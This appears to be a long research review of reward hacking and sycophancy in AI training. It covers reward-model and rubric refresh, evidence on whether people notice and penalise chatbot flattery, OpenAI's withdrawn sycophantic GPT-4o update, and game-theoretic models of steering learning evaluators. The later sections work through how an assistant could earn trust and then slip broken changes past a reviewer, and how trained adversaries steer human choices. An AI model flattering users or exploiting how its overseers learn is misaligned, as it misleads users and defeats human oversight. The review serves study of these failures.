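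Part of the improvement came from having more data, since a reward model that used every round had up to four times as many comparisons by the end. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, which had the same amount of data. They probably improved because they were trained on answers that earlier optimisation had produced. The effect may look larger here than it would elsewhere, because a first reward model trained on so few comparisons was bound to be weak.

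Combining old reward models took less compute than retraining on all the data. With small reward models, it was not clearly better than using the latest one. With the larger size, averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest score had nearly matched the results of retraining on all the data by round four.

Results depended heavily on which version of the system each round of training started from. Systems that continued from the latest version overoptimised early and did not recover. Their average quality stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward models had been refreshed. A new metric can stop rewarding an exploit without undoing the habits the system learned under the old one. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the loss of variety in the system's answers, which leaves training with few alternatives to reinforce. Blending the old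 and new versions gave steady improvement but could not repair the worst runs. Restarting from the original avoids the problem but discards whatever useful things the system had learned, which few developers would want to do every few hours for a live product.

Most of the gains had faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four, whichever options the researchers chose. The average scores also hid part of it. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distribution of the reward model's scores with the judge's, the mismatch grew again at large distances in every round.

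Because the judge never changed, the system could not make it more lenient through flattery, tire it or teach it to prefer a new style. If the judge had a blind spot, refreshing the metric would only have copied that blind spot more accurately, and the judge's scores would not have revealed it.

### Rubrics that change during training

Several newer methods revise a rubric instead of a reward model. *RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of a single revision in a system that writes video scripts. The researchers trained the system with the original rubric, then revised the rubric using evidence from the latest three steps. They trained two copies of the system for 20 more steps, one with each rubric, and made no further revisions. GPT-5.4 independently scored the scripts on fixed criteria. The revised rubric's lead grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20. Since the copies shared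 a starting point and saw the data in the same order, the difference comes from the rubric. The evidence is limited to one update at each of three checkpoints, judged by an AI model.

A fixed rubric can become less useful even if nothing games it. In the *RARE* experiments, more and more of the original criteria became saturated as training went on: nearly every answer met them, so they couldn't separate a good answer from a better one. *EvoRS* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models, which may be accurate on old answers but unable to distinguish between a system's current answers to the same prompt.

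Other methods target exploits directly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, which keeps generating negative rules as new exploits appear during training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes an earlier method, OnlineRubrics, in which a language model proposes new criteria during training and adds them to a pool. Software that revises its own rules may therefore provide at least some of the protection that people would provide under the optimistic hypothesis, and it can revise those rules much more often than people could.

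More frequent revision has its own problems. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods, which update after each small batch, improved for a while and then collapsed. Slower learning could prevent the collapse but hurt performance, so they changed the rule for updating the system. Their simulated judge stayed the same throughout, so changes in the evaluator can't explain the collapse. Frequent revision is also costly, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tries to reduce the expense with small, repeated updates that use feedback from the system in training.

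### Attacking a moving target

Closing an exploit helps little if the next one is just as easy to find. *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, by Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues, measured how well people learn to beat defences that move. Its 304 participants played attackers on a computer network for 50 rounds. In each round, the attacker chose one of five targets or passed. Real targets earned 10 to 20 points, and decoys lost the attacker 5 to 20.

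Each person faced one of three defences. The fixed defence used the same two decoys every time. The randomised defence chose decoys at random, using fixed probabilities that the researchers had calculated with game theory. The adaptive defence used an algorithm that favoured decoys that had caught the attacker before, but occasionally returned to ones it had seldom used.

| Defence | Attackers' average score | Expected score with the best strategy |
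|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 612 | 750 |
| Randomised | 248 | about 447 |
| Adaptive | 173 | changes with play |

The adaptive defence was the hardest to learn, but most of the drop in attackers' scores came from randomising. Even a perfect attacker would score less against the randomised defence than against the fixed one. People also found the randomised defence harder to learn, earning about 55% of the best expected score against it, compared with 82% against the fixed defence. The extra advantage of adapting became clear only after at least 20 rounds.

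That advantage also depended on the attacker. When Gutierrez and colleagues replaced the people with four simple learning programs, the programs averaged between 265 and 332 points against the adaptive defence, well above the human average of 173. An AI system in training can make far more than 50 attempts, and it probably resembles those programs more than it resembles a person playing a ten-minute game for a dollar and a bonus. The experiment therefore supports the idea that adaptation makes exploits harder to learn, but it doesn't show how much harder they would be for an AI system to learn.

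Training can also use randomisation. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each step so that the system can't rely on any one of them, and this requires no extra judging. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such methods don't fix defects in the rubric itself. For example, if the full list omits conciseness, every subset used in training will omit it too. *RubricArmor* instead fixes these defects before training starts.

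In scientific publishing, both sides can adapt. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 230 publications and institutional records. Researchers have found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts, and experiments show that authors can use repeated feedback from an AI reviewer to raise a paper's score. Conferences have responded with new rules and detection tools. The survey concludes that tests on unchanging papers can overstate how reliable an AI reviewer is once authors can query it and adapt. It found much less evidence about what authors do after a new rule takes effect, which is needed to judge whether the rule worked.

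Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied an exploit, its repair and the next exploit. In their game, one simulated humanoid robot tries to run past another. The runner had trained extensively against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers then stopped training the runner and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3% as many training steps. This blocker won 87% of games, compared with 48% for an ordinary blocker, and it never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, but this change made it do worse against ordinary blockers.

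Retraining the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. But when the researchers froze the runner again and repeated the attack, the new blocker won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner. A runner retrained only against the exploit could also no longer play well against an ordinary blocker, and one retrained against both lost 57% of its games to the ordinary blocker, up from 48%.

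Gleave and colleagues still saw some promise in retraining, because the second blocker had to make physical contact and could no longer win by confusing the runner. Repeated retraining might eventually leave only exploits that are difficult to carry out, but they tried only one round, so the experiment doesn't show whether this would happen. The result resembles what happens when developers refresh a reward model, freeze it and train against it for thousands more steps. The refresh removes one exploit, but further training may produce another.

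The game also made it obvious when a repair was needed, because a runner that falls over has lost. When the score is people's approval, a successful exploit leaves the evaluator satisfied, just as good work would, so nobody will collect the judgements needed to close it unless someone notices that the approval was undeserved.

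## Whether people notice flattery and mark it down

People can stop a system from winning approval by flattery only if they notice the flattery, give the answer a lower score because of it, and apply the lesson to later answers, so that flattery in different words doesn't work either.

Suppose a writer shows a chatbot a mediocre short story and it calls the story a masterpiece. She may believe it. She may see through the flattery but enjoy it and press thumbs-up anyway. Or she may press thumbs-down, then believe the chatbot when it praises her business plan. The optimistic hypothesis holds only if she avoids all three mistakes. If half of people avoid the first, half of those avoid the second, and half of those avoid the third, only one in eight avoids all three.

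### Noticing

People recognise sycophancy easily when a researcher asks them to judge someone else's conversation. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues developed a questionnaire for this purpose in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026). In their second study, 291 people each read one conversation between a user and a chatbot about a moral or personal matter. The chatbot had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user's view. Readers rated statements about the chatbot from 1 to 5, such as whether it flattered excessively or questioned the user's assumptions. The final scale has eight statements covering uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (fawning) and excitement.

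The flattering chatbots scored 4.09 on average and the challenging ones 2.70, a difference of 2.32 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of a flattering conversation would give a higher score than a random reader of a challenging one about 95% of the time. In a repeat with 295 new readers and different conversations, the difference was 1.57 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 87% of the time.

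The contrast was stark because one chatbot flattered and the other argued, so readers may have been responding to the arguing as much as to the flattery. The task also did not require people, since three language models applied the same scale to 838 conversations and separated the two kinds even more sharply than the readers did (d between 4.5 and 5.1).

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied people who were using the chatbots themselves. They asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty models. Each student had up to 15 minutes and a different chatbot for each model. One chatbot corrected the student's mistaken ideas about the fault, and the other endorsed them. The researchers varied only agreement, not praise, and didn't tell the students that the chatbots differed.

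Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot. With the agreeing one they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from none. They spent roughly 47% of their working time acting on the agreeing chatbot's bad advice, compared with 3% for the other. Yet their ratings of the two for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. In interviews afterwards, seven of the 24 students described a difference related to sycophancy, five noticed only other differences, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed none.

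Students did notice that their models had improved less with the agreeing chatbot and that it offered fewer alternative ideas, but many blamed their own prompts. One student thought the result was poor because they had asked uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because the questions weren't open-ended. Evaluators learn to mark a system down for a bad outcome only if they attribute the outcome to the system.

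The experiment may understate how many people would eventually notice the flattery. Fifteen minutes is a short time to get to know a chatbot, and many students recalled differences once the interviewer pressed them. The experiment may also exaggerate the harm. A separate model gave both chatbots a description of what the student had misunderstood, which made the correcting chatbot unusually effective, and the researchers encouraged students to state their theories, which gave the flattering chatbot something to agree with.

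| | Rehani and colleagues | Bo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged the chatbot | Readers of other people's conversations | Its own users |
| Their main task | Rating the chatbot | Repairing a model |
| What researchers asked | Direct questions about flattery and agreement | Whether the two chatbots differed |
| What varied | Flattery, agreement and challenge | Agreement with mistaken ideas |
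| Outcome | Readers told the chatbots apart easily | 7 of 24 users described sycophancy |

These two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. Older psychology research suggests that being an onlooker helps people notice flattery even when nobody asks them about it directly. In *Impressions of impression management*, Ham and Vonk (2011) had people read descriptions of behaviour such as "John volunteered to help paint his boss' house". An indirect test indicated that readers spontaneously suspected an ulterior motive.

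The targets of flattery are less suspicious of it than onlookers are, which Vonk attributes to a motive to believe it. Accepting a compliment lets the target think well of herself, while an onlooker gains nothing by accepting it. Agreement is even harder for the target to recognize as flattery. Rehani and colleagues point out that when people think what they have said makes sense, a chatbot that agrees may just seem right. For example, a student who is sure that the fault lies in one part of the code has no reason to be suspicious when the chatbot agrees.

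### How users caught ChatGPT

Some people do catch a chatbot flattering them, without any researcher to prompt them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, covering July to December 2025. The simplest clue was repetition, as when answer after answer opened by calling the question beautiful or fantastic. Other users ran small experiments:

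- One user, who relied on ChatGPT for a startup, proposed bad business ideas on purpose, and it supported them all.
- Some pretended to be a different person and watched whether the verdict changed.
- Others put the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had given praise.
- Some asked the same question in different ways and found that the answer followed the wording.

For most of these tests, people need something outside the conversation to check against. The startup owner knew the ideas were bad, but the debugging students had no such knowledge. One of the students said that wrong answers are easy to spot in a field you know well.

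The Reddit sample can't show how often people notice flattery. Noshin and colleagues searched for 73 terms, including "flattery" and "sycophantic", so they mostly found people who had already noticed it. People who believed the praise had no reason to post about it. Reddit's users are also younger, more Western and more technically minded than the public. The posts are good evidence of how people detect flattery, and they show that people do so outside the laboratory.

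### Marking it down

Noticing alone doesn't lower a score. Suppose a share n of users notice flattery and take p points off for it, while everyone else adds b points because the answer is pleasant. Flattery lowers the average score only if

n × p > (1 − n) × b

If seven users in 24 notice flattery, as in the debugging experiment, it lowers the total score only if each of those seven takes off more than 2.4 times as much as each of the others adds. Users can't do this with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, because a vote against counts no more than a vote for. If everyone votes with such a button, flattery lowers the total only when more than half of users both notice it and vote against it.

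Many people who notice flattery respond in some way other than marking it down. The Reddit users told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, phrased questions to hide the answer they hoped for, or learned to skip the compliments. Some moved to a competitor or stopped using AI for personal matters. These are sensible ways for users to protect themselves, but the developer doesn't learn from them that a particular answer was bad. Users who leave also stop rating, so the remaining ratings come increasingly from people who didn't mind the flattery.

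Noshin and colleagues estimated from word lists that about 10% of the discussion they studied expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9.5% expressed negative ones. Some users credited ChatGPT's encouragement with getting them through trauma or isolation. If a user needed comfort, a high rating for a comforting answer isn't obviously a sign of gaming.

Onlookers don't mark down every kind of sycophancy either. In both of Rehani and colleagues' main studies, readers trusted a chatbot less the more obsequious they found it (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), but slightly more the more excited it seemed (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust (−0.01 and 0.02). Ratings of the quality of the chatbot's information followed the same pattern. Training a system on such ratings would tend to make it less obsequious but would do little to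 reduce uncritical agreement, which harmed the students' debugging.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether recipients discount flattery, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. An earlier version of the paper (2025) reproduces the sycophantic chatbot's instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable.

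Participants gave the sycophantic replies higher marks, not lower ones. They rated the quality of these replies 9–15% higher, reported 6–9% more trust in the chatbot and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. The replies also changed how people saw the dispute:

| Compared with people who got the critical reply | First imagined-dispute experiment | Second | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
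| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

One of the experiments suggests that people can distrust a source without discounting its flattery. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposed AI as less trustworthy and its reply as lower in quality, but sycophancy swayed both groups' judgement of the dispute equally. A user who takes a point off everything a chatbot writes still rates the flattering answer above the honest one, so the lower ratings don't discourage flattery.

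The ratings don't show how many participants noticed the flattery and liked it anyway. Many seem not to have noticed it, since participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as objective, fair or honest. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so part of the gap in ratings may come from dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. A system trained on such ratings would learn to avoid criticism either way.

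Users can mark a system down for an honest correction, even when they need it. One student in Bo and colleagues' study believed that a model with only six inputs could not be overfitting, which means memorising its training data instead of learning a general pattern. The correcting chatbot explained that the model was overfitting. The student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low mark for reliability, because the student still thought it was wrong.

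Research on flattery between people gives a more moderate picture. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) pooled earlier studies of ingratiation, meaning attempts to make oneself liked. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of a person's performance and a significantly larger one on how much others liked that person. The effects varied with the tactic and how transparent it seemed. This suggests that a narrow question about quality should be harder to game than a request for an overall verdict, which invites people to include how much they enjoyed the conversation. Quality ratings still rose in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so a narrower question would reduce the problem without removing it.

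People can also be too suspicious of praise. *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion (2007)* reports four experiments in which consumers reacted to flattery more negatively than the situation warranted. Evaluators this suspicious would not reward flattery, but they would also mark a system down for accurately praising good work. The system could then learn to respond coolly to all work, and users would learn no more about the quality of their work from its responses than from a flatterer's.

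### Carrying the lesson to the next case

Even people who discount flattery at the time may favour the flatterer later. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta showed people a department store leaflet that praised the reader's fashion sense. Participants overwhelmingly recognised it as flattery with an ulterior motive, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*. People who had only five seconds to answer each question rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably than people who could take their time, according to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where the two researchers worked. Chan and Sengupta concluded that the considered judgement had corrected for the pleasant first reaction but had not replaced it.

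They then offered participants a coupon either for this store or for one whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. By then, people had largely stopped discounting the flattery, but the good feeling it produced remained. Bad news about the store, such as high prices, lowered people's considered opinion of it but not their immediate reaction. The effect was weaker when participants had first written about a good quality of their own, and stronger when they had written about something they wanted to change about themselves.

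Judging an assistant's answer differs from choosing a shop after reading its leaflet, because the answer may give advice that turns out badly. Over three days, a user of a coding assistant might forget why the praise annoyed her, but she might also discover that the code doesn't work. Waiting before asking for a rating helps if users see the consequences before they stop marking down the flattery. They probably will if a program crashes, but a user who asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend may never learn what would have happened if she had apologised.

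People who know about sycophancy don't always apply that knowledge. Half of the students in Bo and colleagues' study described everyday chatbots that had contradicted themselves to agree with them. One student said that agreement was a reason to be skeptical of an answer, and that they would prefer a rude chatbot. Yet the same student blamed the poor session with the agreeing chatbot on the questions rather than on the chatbot.

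Experience may still protect people who don't notice flattery. The agreeing chatbot did less harm to the accuracy of students' beliefs if they used language models more often, although these students were no more likely to notice that it was sycophantic. They may have formed habits such as asking for alternatives, which two students said they always did. With only 24 participants, this is weak evidence, but it is the best here that practice helps. Other evidence suggests the opposite. For example, Cheng and colleagues found that people had a greater wish to return after one conversation, and people who talked with a flattering AI for three weeks increasingly preferred AI advice.

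### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the results of fixed tests, quick ratings and more careful human judgement from before the release, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the three.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

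| Source of judgement | Verdict before release |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good; no launch test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers in open-ended conversation | Some said that it "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers did not identify it as the problem. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, the testers had been told to concentrate on tone and style and had no instructions about sycophancy. OpenAI then went with the favourable numbers despite the testers' vague unease.

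The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. Users complained that the model had become fawning. OpenAI monitored feedback and internal signals over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up but did not say how much weight their complaints carried compared with its own monitoring.

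The offline tests missed the flattery because none of them tested for it, which is how fixed metrics usually fail. The thumbs votes were recent human judgements, but they helped to cause the problem, and collecting them more often would have made it worse. The useful signals came from people who had talked with the model at length and from members of the public who cared enough to complain. Complaints also give a minority more influence than votes do, since a developer may act on a few thousand angry users even when most ratings are favourable. People also read each other's conversations online, and onlookers are better placed to notice flattery than the person being flattered.

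Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who quotes OpenAI's account at length, wrote that the biggest mistake seemed to be letting automated tests and user trials overrule the experts. That is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine, and without that number we can't tell how much a vague warning should count. On the three-step test, the experts partly noticed the flattery, and the company's decision rule gave their discount almost no weight.

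To secure the third step, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the metrics look good. The new tests turn what people learned into a fixed metric. A written test avoids the forgetting that Chan and Sengupta's participants seemed to show after three days, but it covers only the forms of flattery that its designers thought of. OpenAI also said that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help where users eventually discover that advice was bad, but it could favour flattery where they only become less resistant to it over time.

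People have continued to complain publicly since then, but not always about flattery. In the Reddit posts from later in 2025, one user objected that versions released after May agreed with everything, while others complained when ChatGPT seemed cold.

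## How an evaluator's way of learning can be exploited

An evaluator who sees through flattery still learns from experience, and the system she judges supplies much of that experience. The system can therefore steer her by exploiting the way she learns. Game theorists have modeled this steering precisely, mainly for auctions and pricing, and experiments show that it works on people.

### Regret and the Stackelberg value

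Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study two players who repeat the same game many times. The learner makes her choices with a learning algorithm. The optimiser knows what kind of algorithm it is and plans ahead. Here the learner stands for the evaluator and the optimiser for the system. Their payoffs never change, so the model covers steering but not changes in what the evaluator values. It uses five ideas:

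- Regret is the amount by which the learner fell short of what she would have earned by making one choice in every round, whichever choice looks best in hindsight.
- A no-regret learner has a regret per round that shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the optimiser does.
- A mean-based learner keeps a running total of what each choice would have earned so far, and rarely makes a choice whose total is well behind the best. Several standard algorithms work this way.
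- Swap regret is a stricter measure. It takes all the rounds in which the learner made a particular choice, asks how much better some other choice would have done in those rounds, and adds up the answers for all her choices.
- The Stackelberg value is what the optimiser would earn per round if it announced its strategy in advance and the learner gave her best reply. The strategy can involve chance, such as "Top half the time".

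Suppose a programmer decides whether to check each change that a coding assistant makes. Checking takes a minute, and accepting a broken change loses her ten, so checking isn't worth her time if fewer than one change in ten is broken. Suppose broken changes are also easier to produce, so the assistant does best when she accepts as many of them as possible. It could announce that just under 10% of its changes will be broken, and her best reply would still be to accept every change. The best payoff the assistant can get by committing to an announced strategy like this is called its Stackelberg value.

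The assistant might try to do better through timing, by making 90 good changes to win the programmer's trust and then 10 broken ones. After the good changes, checking would have wasted 90 minutes in total. Checking each broken change would have saved a net nine minutes, so the total only returns to zero after the last one. A programmer who decides by running totals therefore never checks, and 10 broken changes in 100 get through. But the assistant could have got as many through by announcing its error rate.

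Deng and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the learner has only two choices. In their main results, they compare what the optimiser can earn per round with the Stackelberg value, ignoring amounts that become negligible in a long game.

| Situation | What the optimiser can earn |
|---|---|
| Any no-regret learner | At least the Stackelberg value |
| No-regret learner with two choices | No more than the Stackelberg value |
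| No-regret learner in a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss | No more than the Stackelberg value |
| Learner with no swap regret | No more than the Stackelberg value |
| Mean-based learner with three or more choices | More than the Stackelberg value in some games |

The optimiser can secure the guarantee in the top row simply by repeating a strategy very close to the one it would have announced, because the learner then discovers her best reply. The proof assumes that none of the learner's choices is redundant, meaning that no mixture of the others always does at least as well.

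### A game with three choices

Deng and colleagues prove the result in the last row of the table with a small game. In each cell, the optimiser's payoff comes first and the learner's second. The 0.1 stands for a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimiser loses 2 points a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than zero whatever the learner does. Its Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

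Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the option with the highest running total. The optimiser plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500.

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Totals afterwards (Left, Mid, Right) | Optimiser earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

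The optimiser averages 0.9 points a round, and this average approaches 1 as the small payoff shrinks. Mid is the right reply to Bottom, but the learner never plays it, because Mid fell 500 points behind during the 500 rounds of Top and needs the whole second half to catch up.

Mid roughly corresponds to thorough checking, which wastes time when the work is good but is useful when the work is bad. Left corresponds to accepting everything, and Right to something in between, such as skimming. After a long run of good work, thorough checking has a very poor record. When accepting everything starts to go wrong, the evaluator therefore moves to skimming, which has a better record. An evaluator who could only accept everything or check thoroughly would have to return to checking.

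The learner in this game has no regret in the ordinary sense. She earned 50 points, lost 50 and then earned nothing, so her total is zero, the same as the best single choice would have given her. Durmann and Kleber (2026) work through the same game in *Mean-based algorithms* and conclude that mean-based learners are "predictable" and not necessarily "exploitable". She would also have earned zero if the optimiser had announced its best strategy. But her swap regret is large, because in each of the 450 rounds when she played Right, Mid would have earned her a point. A developer who compared an evaluator's overall results with those of any one fixed policy could therefore miss the steering.

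Durmann and Kleber describe a more realistic version in auctions. A seller starts with low prices, which teach the buyer's algorithm that high bids are profitable, and then raises the prices. The algorithm keeps bidding high because its totals still include the early bargains. Hartline (2026) writes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that, in theory, the seller can eventually take everything the buyer would have gained from trading, which is more than a monopolist could earn by setting the best fixed price.

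Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that no efficient method can always come close to the best plan for steering a learner, even if it knows the learner's algorithm exactly. The proof covers a broad class of mean-based learners and rests on the standard assumption that P and NP differ. This worst-case result offers an evaluator little reassurance, because in the three-choice game a single change of behaviour halfway through is enough to exploit the learner.

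### Learning speed and who leads

Learning faster doesn't by itself protect an evaluator from exploitation. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) shows why, using constant-sum games and a common mean-based algorithm. The algorithm's learning rate, η, sets how strongly it reacts to past payoffs. If η is low, the learner is slow to abandon poor choices, and the optimiser playing against it can gain an amount proportional to 1/η. If η is high, the optimiser can in many games alternate between two strategies so that the learner is always reacting to the previous move, which gains the optimiser an amount proportional to ηT over T rounds. Setting η near 1/√T balances these gains and limits the optimiser's total to roughly √T, so its average gain per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

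Noisy information doesn't necessarily protect the learner either. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives the example of a goalkeeper who leans towards whichever side has paid off in past penalties, and a kicker who knows this rule. Even if the goalkeeper's records contain random errors that the kicker can't see, she can still gain on the order of √T over T penalties under fairly general conditions. Both results concern constant-sum games, which limit the learner's losses. An evaluator and an AI system can usually both gain from good work, so their game isn't constant-sum and the optimiser's advantage may not shrink over time.

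An evaluator who keeps adjusting to the system also lets the system commit first. It can settle on a way of behaving, and she will find her best response to it. A designer who publishes a fixed metric commits first herself, so she can choose the metric knowing that the system will do whatever scores best. This is an advantage only if she can predict what that will be, and designers often can't.

In one important sense, an evaluator that learns slowly can lead the system it evaluates. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies people who alter their data to get a better decision from an algorithm, as spammers do to get past a filter. It proves that when one side updates much more often than the other, and both learn competently, the slower side leads. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers write whatever gets past it,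 and the filter's designer leads. If the filter retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to plan for the filter's reaction, so they lead.

So an evaluator who rarely changes her standards acts as the leader, like the designer of a fixed metric. A mean-based learner is a follower because she updates after every round, but she gives so much weight to old evidence that her replies are out of date. The optimiser in the three-choice game exploits that delay.

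People also steer fast algorithms in practice. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-sharing drivers who sometimes log off together, wait for the platform's pricing algorithm to detect a shortage of drivers and raise fares, and then log back on.

But following can be better for both sides. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' models, an algorithm predicts people's scores from their data, and people can shift their data by up to two units to raise their scores. The numbers below are for a case where a one-unit difference in honest data corresponds to a one-point difference in the true outcome.

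| Who leads | How far people shift their data | Error this adds to the predictions | Points people gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's designer | 2 units | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The people | 1 unit | 0.25 | 0.50 |

People who anticipate the algorithm's reaction limit their exaggeration because they know that too much would make the algorithm give the data less weight. Similarly, a system that planned for an evaluator's reaction might flatter her less than one that didn't, since heavy flattery would teach her to ignore praise.

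In RLHF, either side can lead. During training, the system updates thousands of times against a frozen reward model, so the developers lead. After release, an assistant may stay the same for weeks while its users change their habits daily, so the assistant leads. That matters only if the assistant has been optimised for how users will react later, for example by training it on whether they come back. Training that rewards only single answers does not particularly encourage a system to build up a record over 500 rounds.

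### Steering people

The learners in these theorems are algorithms, and people behave less regularly. However, Hartline reports that a method that assumes people have low regret predicted their behaviour better than classical economic models did in data from several experiments.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether an adversary could steer people's choices. They first trained a neural network to imitate those choices, using records of ordinary play. They then trained the adversary by trial and error against this simulated person, because training it against real people would have been far too slow. In RLHF, a system is trained against a reward model for the same reason. Finally, they tested the adversary on new participants.

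In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and a smiling face appeared when they earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would give a reward. It was meant to steer people toward one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards.

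Simulations showed how the adversary did it:

- It began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once a person had settled on the target, it assigned the other square's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square and would never see them.
- It then rewarded the target only now and then, which was enough to keep people choosing it and saved rewards for later.
- If a person tried the other square, it briefly made the target pay more often.
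- Some simulated people who tried the other square and got nothing tended to return to the target in the next round. The adversary used that round to get rid of one of the other square's rewards.

Participants saw only the rewards for the squares they chose, so they couldn't know that the squares were equally rewarding. Evaluators are often in the same position. A user who accepts an assistant's answer rarely finds out what a second opinion would have been.

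The adversary needed a good model of its target. Dezfouli and colleagues built another adversary to steer Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its estimate of each choice's value. In simulations, each adversary did well against the kind of learner it had trained on and poorly against the other.

| Adversary trained on | Target choices by simulated people | Target choices by Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
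| People's choices | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.4% |

An evaluator whose way of learning is unusual or unknown should therefore be harder to steer. But secrecy may not last long, because data from only 484 people, none of whom had faced an adversary, were enough to build the model of human choice. Developers of popular assistants have records of far more people.

The second task tested attention more than learning. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 rounds. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and had no information about how each person was responding. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to slip, but spread them out enough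 that people didn't become alert again. A reviewer checking a long list of an assistant's changes could have the same weakness.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the participant received 20 units of money and could invest any amount of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. They trained another adversary to make the two players' earnings equal and tested it on 155 people. The gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayment. The same technique can therefore help people or exploit them,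 depending on what the adversary is trained to achieve.

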